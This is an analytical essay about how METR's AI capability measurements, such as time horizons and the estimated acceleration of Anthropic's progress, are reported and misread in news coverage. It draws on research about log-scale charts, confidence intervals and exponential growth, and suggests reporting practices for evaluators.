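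METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgment was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

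The result means that Anthropic gained roughly as many index points in one year as it had previously gained in two, not that its models became twice as capable. The result is also sensitive to the kind of distortion that worries Lewis. If a point near the top of the scale takes only 70% as much improvement as a point lower down, the true acceleration is 1.3 times rather than 1.9.

The acceleration also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own index scores higher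 than Epoch's.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

After METR published its report, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments. nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI had also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. AI agents may still have caused Anthropic's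 acceleration, but they weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's, so a company's progress can double in speed without them.

Alternatively, part of the rise may have been a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, combined with a slope about 1.6 times the old one. The uncertainty around each point is large enough that several such lines fit. A jump with no change in slope fits less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that you could believe in a jump if you looked only at public models, but not once you include unreleased ones.

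Outsiders can do little to settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions are a reason to give METR's judgment some weight, but not to assume that the hidden evidence is conclusive.

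### From twice as fast to superintelligence

Public accounts of the assessment range from close paraphrases to forecasts of superintelligence. The Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, begins by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year ago. It explains further down that the estimate is about "well specified tasks". A reader who stopped at the first sentence might wrongly conclude that Anthropic was releasing products twice as often, or that all of its models' abilities were improving twice as fast.

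Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made a more careful inference, concluding that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

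The conclusion is plausible, but the published numbers don't establish it. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of two, and METR's baseline may not be the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

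Cotra then works out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and normally supplies half of the progress, then methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' labor. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

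speed of finding methods = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed of research takes nine times the labor, the top of Cotra's range of about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

Small changes at the start of this calculation make a big difference by the end. The table applies the same assumptions to the range that METR said would not surprise it. It does not yet allow for discoveries running out.

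| Overall speedup | Speedup in finding methods | Increase in labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

These figures also assume that AI caused the whole speedup. Cotra notes that the estimate of ten agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put the gain at about 12 times. EconoTimes says METR gave those reports limited weight because staff had answered quick Slack polls without much thought. METR has good reason to be wary, since developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

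Cotra claims that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the research that produces still better AI, extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz similarly extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) in less than a year. If you accept the condition, the forecast is reasonable as a rough calculation. But the 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it doesn't show whether progress was still speeding up at the end. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

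In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one even when computing power stays the same. A doubled rate of progress could come from a feedback loop that is gaining strength or from one that gives a large boost and then fades as discoveries get harder.

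## How results become headlines and how readers take in charts

A full statement of a time horizon includes the success rate, the confidence interval, the kind of task and whose working time the hours refer to. Few headlines have room for all four. Three of METR's results from 2026 were retold many times, and leaving out details sometimes made AI look stronger than the evidence supported and sometimes weaker.

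### Claude Opus 4.6

In results published on February 20, 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon on software tasks at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, and called the measurement extremely noisy. On March 3 METR corrected its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

Sky News covered the result in a story that Coast FM republished. The story specified that the tasks were software tasks and included the success rate, explaining that a 50% measure means AI fails as often as it succeeds and that a business run on those terms wouldn't last very long. It omitted the 14.5 hours and the interval, but it said the range of possible values was extremely large and quoted METR's Joel Becker as saying the staff were "increasingly nervous" about their measurements.

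The story then made too much of this uncertainty by saying that AI progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down". Even the bottom of METR's interval was well above the roughly 3.2 hours that a seven-month doubling time predicted. Progress could have fallen short of the faster pace since 2024, but the result didn't make a slowdown as likely as a speedup.

The headline erred in the other direction, claiming that AI was developing so fast that it was becoming hard to measure. Measurement was becoming hard because METR had too few long tasks, which are expensive to create. Slower progress would have caused the same problem later.

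Some of the most dramatic language came from a METR researcher. In a note to college friends, which Sky quoted, the researcher predicted that the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". That is a personal forecast that a time horizon on software tasks can't establish, but Sky's readers saw the two together.

In a March article about how people misunderstand the chart, Thompson introduced it by saying that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take humans more than 14 hours. This was a fair report of the number METR had announced in February, but METR had replaced that number two weeks before the article appeared. The sentence also left out the success rate and the interval.

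The next month the New York Times ran a long profile of METR, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). It says that the length of task an AI agent could complete "reliably" had been doubling every seven months, but the trend is for a 50% success rate, which few people would call reliable. The article also presents the chart as showing how long agents can work before getting stuck. That is close to the first misreading METR's results page rejects, that the chart measures how long agents can run. The article does correctly say that the tasks are limited to programming and AI research and that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.

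### Claude Mythos Preview

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with an estimated 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks.

Several retellings were accurate. The Decoder included the 50% success rate, the qualifier "at least" and the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Every, a technology publication, explained that the hours are human time rather than the model's running time, and that at 80% success the horizon was only a little over three hours. It also noted that METR had no measurements for two rival models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so Mythos's big lead over the next model on the chart wasn't necessarily a lead over every model on the market.

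A single sentence can understate one part of a result and overstate another. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the economics writer James Pethokoukis's newsletter Faster, Please!, said that Mythos had completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. It kept METR's warning about noise. But "some tasks" is a much weaker claim than a 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, yet its curve gives it about a one-in-six chance on a 16-hour task, so it too could be expected to complete some. The article also described METR's tests as "difficult real-world tasks", which makes them sound closer to ordinary jobs than they are.

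Many people on social media took the result as a sign that superhuman AI was near. Marcus wrote a rebuttal that included the success rate and the kind of task, which the panicked posts had mostly left out. He also pointed out that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, so the jump on METR's chart might be partly specific to software.

But METR's chart does offer some evidence about reliability, so Marcus went too far in saying that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. Every point on the chart comes from a curve that also predicts success on shorter tasks. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three, the curve predicts that Mythos has about a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task. That isn't good enough for work nobody checks, and the prediction is only as accurate as the curve.

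Marcus also accepted the claim that Mythos "basically solves all the tasks" in METR's suite at the 50% level. A 50% horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean this, because the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length.

People also easily mistake a task's length for its difficulty. The newsletter Understanding AI divided GPT-5's horizon of around three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and said GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder". The quotation marks are needed because the ratio measures length, not difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one.

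### A week of human work

The title of METR's November update warns that the capabilities Kinniment and colleagues studied are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure", and it limits this claim to capabilities relevant to AI research and development.

Two days later a Pakistani technology site published *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, by Hamza Faisal (2026). Faisal credits The Information, a technology news site, with the finding that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. His article gives neither the success rate nor the interval. If the figure is METR's usual 50% horizon, the headline would be true of only half of such tasks, and a model would fail the rest.

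The headline also left out the kind of task, although its second half says that AI still fails "the judgment test". The article itself is much better. It explains that the result applies to work with checkable answers, that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and that METR had only a few tasks involving judgment. Like Newsroom America, it reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

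Faisal ends by understating AI's progress, saying it is getting better "far slower" at work where nobody can say for sure what a good result looks like. METR's finding was about how well models did such work, not how fast they were improving at it. The newest models had improved at designing evaluations over the past year, but performance on such tasks is too hard to measure for anyone to call that progress fast or slow.

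Faisal's article makes two smaller errors with numbers. Naam's ratio of extrapolated to internal horizons was 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Faisal gives Google's internal horizon before OpenAI's but lists the ratios as 33 and 41, so a reader would match each ratio to the wrong company. The article also says that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, the same mistake as in Newsroom America's summary. METR's main estimate in 2025 was seven months, so this error makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like almost no change.

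Comparing the headline with company data can cause a more serious misreading. The internal horizons, nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, are for 80% success, a stricter standard than the one used for the headline's working week. Readers who compare them will probably attribute the whole difference to the gap between tests and real work, when part of it comes from the stricter success rate.

The table shows what four of these articles told readers about the results or trend they covered.

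| Article | Success rate | Interval | Kind of task | Whose time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast FM, February | 50%, with an explanation | Very wide, no numbers | Software | People in general |
| The Star, April | "Reliably" | None | Programming and AI research | Expert developers |
| Marcus, May | 50%, with a mention of 80% | None | Software | Software engineers |
| Faisal, November | None for the week | None | Work with checkable answers | Human experts, mostly estimated |

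Four articles are too few to show what news coverage usually leaves out. All four conveyed the kind of task, but none gave the interval in numbers or mentioned that the people METR timed were new to the projects they worked on. An experienced programmer reading them could easily compare the horizon with a day spent on familiar code.

### Where exaggeration enters

A study of British health research found that much of the exaggeration in science news that journalists are blamed for was already in the press releases. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011 with the original research papers and the 668 news stories that followed.

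Between a third and two fifths of the press releases went further than the paper in each of three ways: giving readers more direct advice, claiming a cause where the paper had found only a correlation, or applying animal research to people. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate if the press release had done so.

| Kind of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | After a release that didn't exaggerate |
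|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 86% | 10% |

These differences are large, but the study was observational. Press officers and journalists may independently be tempted to exaggerate some findings in the same way. Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomized trial with 312 press releases. News headlines followed the wording of the releases, but random assignment had only a small effect, partly because press offices often didn't use their assigned wording. The trial supports a causal link but doesn't confirm that it is as strong as the table suggests.

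The finding supports Marcus and Davis's complaint that METR's blog and tweets claimed more than its paper did. It is also consistent with better coverage such as Sky's story, which conveyed how uncertain the Opus 4.6 result was because a METR employee said so in an interview. The comparison is limited, because METR's results mostly reach the public as a chart on social media, which people interpret for themselves before any journalist writes about it.

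### Straight lines and steep curves

No published experiment seems to have tested how readers understand charts of AI capability. The closest evidence comes from studies of other charts with the same features, some more relevant than others.

The closest match is a study of log scales, *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020). In spring 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a chart of Covid-19 deaths. Half saw a linear axis and half saw a log axis. When asked whether deaths had risen more in one week or another, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with only 41% of the log group. The log group also predicted the death toll a week later less accurately.

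Even trained scientists often misread logarithmic charts. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (2018), Duncan Menge and colleagues reported a survey that 623 members of the Ecological Society of America completed. On the main measure of understanding, 93% read the graphs correctly with ordinary axes and 56% with log axes. The log graphs had two logarithmic axes, which made them harder to read than METR's chart, where only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

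One reader made this mistake in a comment under Marcus's article, arguing that linear progress looks exponential on a log scale and that METR's results would show steady incremental gains on an ordinary axis. In fact, steady incremental gains would flatten out on a log scale, and METR's straight line becomes a steep upward curve on an ordinary axis. The reader concluded that the chart exaggerates progress, but the log scale makes the latest jumps look smaller.

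It is less clear whether the choice of axis changes what people want done. Romano and colleagues found that it affected worry and policy preferences, but Semra Sevi and colleagues found no effect on support for confinement in a Canadian experiment (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, 2020). People may misread a chart without changing their views, especially if they have already made up their minds about the subject.

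An ordinary axis makes individual values easier to read, but people still struggle to project the curve forward. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing numbers in a table or graph and asked them to estimate a later value. Often, two thirds of the participants guessed less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

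If a time horizon doubles from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours, five more doublings will bring it to 512 hours. Someone who sees that the last step added 8 hours and adds 8 for each of the next five will get 56 hours, about a ninth of the right answer.

Joris Lammers and colleagues later found the same error in three studies of Americans in March 2020, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). Participants tended to think of the virus's spread as linear. When the researchers told them to avoid this mistake, participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and became more supportive of social distancing, so instructions can sometimes help.

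How someone describes the growth also matters. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when given a doubling time instead of a percentage growth rate. METR already reports doubling times, so its readers may do somewhat better than the participants in the older experiments.

These results support part of what FAI calls "exponential blindness". People who accept that a quantity is growing exponentially still tend to underestimate where it will end up. But the growth in the experiments was exponential by design or, with the virus, because it was spreading unchecked at the time. Someone who expects METR's trend to level off may be making a different judgment about the world, not a mistake in arithmetic, and the experiments can't be used to distinguish the two.

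### Error bars and forecast cones

Readers who do see an interval may not know how to interpret it, even if they publish intervals themselves. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Sarah Belia and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to take a short online test. It showed two averages with error bars and asked them to move one average until the difference was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 respondents were badly wrong, and they tended to treat confidence intervals and standard error bars as if they were the same.

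Readers can't reliably tell whether a difference is significant by checking whether the error bars overlap, because the answer depends on what the bars represent, and many people don't read the label. When two independent averages have equally long 95% confidence intervals that just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Bars showing one standard error are about half as long, and when they just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, which isn't significant.

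METR's charts are even harder to read because the intervals are lopsided in hours, the models attempted the same tasks, and the axis is logarithmic. If researchers have trouble with the simple case, most people on social media probably can't tell from two overlapping intervals whether Opus 4.6 is better than Opus 4.5.

A confidence interval can also mislead readers who know it describes an average but forget how much single cases vary. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman (2020) tested this in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*. Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder as far as possible, and could pay to use a special boulder that tended to go further. Some saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals for the average distance. Others saw the same averages with 95% prediction intervals, which are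 wider because they show where a single slide is likely to end up. People who saw the confidence intervals offered more money for the special boulder and overestimated how much it would help.

In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Sam Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that doctors, data scientists and university faculty were similarly confused, despite their expertise.

This mistake is easy to make with benchmark scores because a large test can have a very narrow interval. If a model scores 80% on 50,000 questions, the interval is about 0.7 points wide, but the model still gets one question in five wrong, and a user asking a single question can't tell in advance whether the answer will be right. The boulder experiment suggests that a precise-looking score could make people expect the model to be more consistent. The risk is probably smaller with time horizons, since recent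 intervals are so wide that few readers would think the results are precise.

Forecasts of AI progress often show a range that widens over time, like the cone on a hurricane map. The US National Hurricane Center draws its cone so that the center of the storm should stay inside it about two thirds of the time. The cone widens because forecasts for later days are less accurate, and it doesn't show the size of the storm.

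In *Misinterpretations of the "cone of uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 hurricane season*, Kenneth Broad and colleagues (2007) described how people focused on the line down the middle or assumed places outside the cone were safe. When Hurricane Charley came ashore within the cone but away from the central line, many residents were surprised. In *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations*, Ian Ruginski and colleagues (2016) asked participants to judge the likely damage to an oil platform from different hurricane maps. Participants who saw a cone tended to think the storm would grow as it traveled.

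Replacing the cone with a bundle of possible tracks reduced that misunderstanding but caused another. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Lace Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Sarah Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people expected more damage at a spot if one of the tracks happened to cross it.

Readers seem likely to follow the middle line in AI forecasts too, because news stories often reduce a range of dates to a single year. The belief that a wider cone means a bigger storm may carry over less well, because a hurricane map shows a physical area and a chart of time horizons does not. A tall error bar on the newest model might still impress people for the wrong reason, since its top is far above every earlier result.

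### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Evaluators might leave out intervals because they fear losing people's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people in total and used facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some people saw only a number, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

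People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of that drop, and numerical ranges had little or no effect on trust. On this evidence, the words "extremely noisy" could reduce trust in METR more than its interval of 6 to 98 hours would.

That comparison goes beyond the results, because the top of METR's interval is 16 times the bottom, and official statistics rarely have such a wide range. A reader could reasonably trust METR as much as before because it was open about the interval, and still decide that the 14.5-hour figure isn't worth remembering.

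## What evaluators can do to reduce misreading

Evaluators have tried many ways to make their results harder to misread, and METR has probably tried more than most. These methods don't seem to have been tested in controlled experiments on AI results. The evidence on whether they work comes mostly from how journalists and bloggers retold particular results, and from experiments on other kinds of charts and statistics.

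### Putting the limits in the headline figure

In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and marked anything above 16 hours as unreliable, to stop people from treating the newest point on the chart as exact. According to The Decoder, METR said its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but not well enough for precise comparisons or extrapolations.

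The Decoder built its headline around that limit. The newsletter Faster, Please! turned the bound into "roughly 16 hours".

The wording "at least 16 hours" is also flawed because it sounds like a minimum, but METR's 95% interval started at 8.5 hours. METR seems to have meant that its best guess was 16 hours or more and that it didn't want to be more exact. "Probably more than 8.5 hours" would have been a safer bound.

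If an evaluator won't give a number, other people may supply one. By the autumn, forecasters were converting newer models' index scores into time horizons. Naam's article gives one result, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is well beyond the range in which METR trusted its own measurements.

METR normally puts the success rate and the interval in the same sentence as the estimate. Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that evaluators lose little or no trust by giving a numerical range. But people can repeat a range correctly and still misdescribe what it means. Mowshowitz repeated METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup at Anthropic but called it a confidence interval, when METR had offered it as a judgment about which values wouldn't surprise it. The summary also left out that the estimate was for well-specified tasks. EconoTimes said in its first sentence that the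 cause of the speedup was uncertain, but its headline gave the figure of 1.9 without a range.

METR also shows 80% horizons, so that people don't mistake an even chance of success for reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Anyone who sees both figures will realize that the model can't be relied on to do half a day's work.

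The Decoder went further and concluded that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks", because its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. The two figures are weak evidence for this, because a few careless failures on easy tasks can widen the gap between them.

Analysts disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too short or too long. In a note for METR, Barry found that reasonable alternative curves up to double them for recent models. Moss argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

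The curve that predicted best in Barry's tests has the same slope for every model. If METR adopted it, every model's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon. The 80% figure would still remind readers that a 50% horizon doesn't mean reliable performance, but it would add no information about any particular model.

On the Arena leaderboard, tied ranks discourage companies from boasting about a lead of a few points. But they also favor models with few votes, which have wider intervals. Suppose the top model's interval runs from 1,445 to 1,455. A model rated 1,430 with an interval from 1,425 to 1,435 ranks below it. With fewer votes, the same model's interval might run from 1,410 to 1,450, and it would share first place. A new model can therefore start in joint first and fall as votes come in, even if its rating never changes.

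### Explaining, correcting and sharing

In a Q&A about the chart on its results page, METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and gives three reasons.

This takes very little effort, and the coronavirus experiments by Lammers and colleagues showed that warning people about a specific mistake can help. But people who see the chart on social media may never visit the page. In April, about two months after the page went live, the Star called the chart a "Rorschach test" in which optimists see human-level AI arriving soon and people worried about AI safety see a coming catastrophe.

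METR also numbers the versions of its task suites and keeps the results from both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 on the page. This helps readers avoid mistaking a change in the tasks for a change in AI, as they might have when the doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days without any new models.

A public log lists METR's updates, including the March 2026 correction to its curve fitting. Barry's note gives the size of the mistake, which the log entry omits, and includes a table of the other main sources of uncertainty. Barry admits that finding one clear mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others".

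Critics can use such an admission against METR, but a log that nobody reads is a bigger problem. Two weeks after METR lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 to 12 hours, Thompson was still reporting more than 14 hours.

METR's most useful practice may be releasing its data and analysis code. Nguyen and Fithian, Moss, and ErnestScribbler all reanalyzed METR's results, and much of what is known about the chart's weaknesses comes from work like theirs. But companies can also use published information to train for the test, so METR keeps most of its tasks private and asks developers not to train on the public ones. Even task descriptions can help companies. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's published descriptions to argue that a company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on hacking contests.

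When evaluators can't share their evidence, they can at least describe what is missing. METR begins its assessment of Anthropic by explaining that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's account of the hidden evidence, but they know how much of the case they can't check.

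### Describing the people in the comparison

"Human-level" means little unless evaluators describe the people they tested. METR, for example, says that most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and that those who did software tasks had more experience than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks.

The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much the choice of human testers can matter. It uses a different kind of horizon, based on where a model's success curve crosses the curve for METR's human testers. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two curves hardly differed, and the horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same calculation gives 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when AI matches people changes far less,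 from early to late 2026.

METR's own horizons are less fragile, but they also depend on choices about the human times. In a note for METR, Kwa says the average human times would be about 25% longer if METR used the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean.

*Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 comparisons between people and AI, identifies many shortcomings, and provides a checklist for reporting who took part and how. Evaluators can fill in a checklist easily, but recruiting better participants is expensive. A full description also gives critics more material. Witkin, for example, used METR's account of its human testers to attack the chart.

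### Diagnostic plots and checklists

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two extra plots alongside time horizons. Both address the belief that equal steps on METR's chart represent equal advances in ability.

The time-to-difficulty plot has a dot for each task, showing how long the task takes people and how hard it is for AI, with a curve fitted through the dots. Human time is a good guide to difficulty where the curve is steep. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a longer horizon within that range reflects little improvement in AI's ability.

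The conditional success plot shows each model's predicted chance of success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. It orders the models by release date and has a line for each task length, showing how success has changed. If the lines for two lengths are close together, the longer tasks are barely harder for AI than the shorter ones.

The plots could be especially useful for suites with longer tasks, such as the one in METR's November update. Nguyen and Fithian point out that checks on METR's usual straight-line model wouldn't reveal another flat stretch at those lengths. But the conditional success plot is a tool for specialists. Nguyen and Fithian admit that it makes exponential progress harder to see and that its vertical axis is unintuitive.

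For the public, evaluators might instead report a model's chance of completing a task of a given length, which people can understand without knowing what a time horizon is. For example, the fitted curve for Claude Mythos implies about a 91% chance of completing a one-hour software task. As models improve, however, this percentage would soon approach 100% and stop showing progress.

Nguyen and Fithian also provide a checklist of five questions:

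1. Are the tasks representative of real ones?
2. Can one ability score per model and one difficulty score per task explain the results well?
3. Does human time have the same objective meaning for every task, and did the evaluators measure it well?
4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI?
5. Do equal differences in horizon mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

Their plots help with only the last two questions, and only if the answers to the others are yes. Many public misreadings involve the first and third questions, when people apply METR's results to other jobs or to experts working on familiar code.

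The fourth question also matters when applying time horizons outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a reporting standard for AI companies, with a three-page template for reporting tests of potentially dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and makes eight recommendations. Only about 16% of the papers it reviewed used statistical tests to compare models.

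There is little evidence on whether developers follow these standards. Even if they do, the standards mainly help people who read technical reports. A company can complete every item on a checklist and still advertise its best score without an interval.

### Real work and advance statements

When evaluators publish results on real work next to benchmark scores, readers are less likely to assume that success on one carries over to the other. METR's February progress report covered time horizons alongside a study of how much AI speeds up programmers and an automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, though these are still tests rather than ordinary work.

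The November update is a good sign that pairing results can work. Newsroom America's headline said that AI was still gaining on checkable tasks but lagged on judgment. Faisal's headline also mentioned judgment, though it left out the success rate for a week's work.

Evidence from real work is expensive to collect, and much of it belongs to AI companies, which decide what to release. Comparing benchmark results with this evidence can also mislead people in a new way, by suggesting that the benchmark results are wrong. A benchmark result can be correct even if the same models do much worse at other work, although Naam's title calls the most important charts in AI "wrong". The mistake is to treat the result as a forecast of that other work.

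Evaluators can also explain what a result would show before anyone achieves it. When the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was about 8%, Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score alone would not suggest that AI could do research independently. Because they said this early, nobody can accuse them of inventing the limit after scores passed 70%. Kwa's list of the conclusions he still defends is clear, but he published it nine months after METR's original paper, when the chart was already famous.

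Published forecasts help in a similar way. Cotra published a range for what the longest time horizon would be at the end of 2026, then wrote seven weeks later that the range was much too low. Because the forecast was public, readers could see exactly what Cotra had got wrong.

METR's policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. This limits its freedom to release only the striking results, although METR still decides which models to test and which estimates are good enough to publish.

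### Whether caveats can survive

Kwa expects people to strip out the caveats whatever evaluators do. Retellings of METR's results suggest that he is mostly right about caveats kept apart from the number, such as those in METR's answers to common questions. Caveats seem to last longer when they are part of the news. The Decoder's headline about Mythos was that METR could barely measure it, so someone who read only the headline would still have learned the most important caveat. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update does the same, giving equal weight to rapid improvement and the growing difficulty of measuring it.

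Witkin argues that the choice of main chart matters more than the caveats around it, so METR should have led with the messier half of its tasks. He is right that many people will see only one chart. But leading with the messier half could have misled people too. Success rates on those tasks never rose above 30%, so readers could easily have missed that models were improving about as fast on them as on tidy ones. METR could have shown the two halves side by side, which would have made both the low success rates and the progress visible.

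Evaluators can also add so many qualifications that the public has no measure it can use. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that if a busy policymaker could follow only one indicator, it should arguably be METR's chart. That is reasonable, but Fox's opening summary says that the best models can solve tasks that take people eight hours or more, and leaves the nuances for later. A policymaker who stopped there would understand the trend but could easily think the models were reliable.

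Thompson argues that a chart becomes more popular but less exact when it turns into a meme. Evaluators may not be able to prevent this, but they can make the most important details harder to remove by putting them in the sentence that states the main result. These details are the kind of task, the success rate and a rough range. Details of the curve fitting can go elsewhere.

### An announcement rewritten

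METR's statement about Claude Opus 4.5 says that the model "has a 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins", followed by a 95% confidence interval in brackets, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This is accurate, but it is easy to shorten to "nearly five hours". A version that is harder to misquote might read:

> Claude Opus 4.5 fails more often than it succeeds on self-contained software tasks above a certain length. We estimate that length at between 2 and 20 hours of work for a skilled person new to the project. Our best guess is about 5 hours, but we have too few long tasks to be sure. Even on half-hour tasks, the model probably fails about one time in five.

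The kind of task comes first because people often shorten a sentence by cutting the end. Readers can also tell from "self-contained" that the result may not apply to work that depends on colleagues or earlier conversations.

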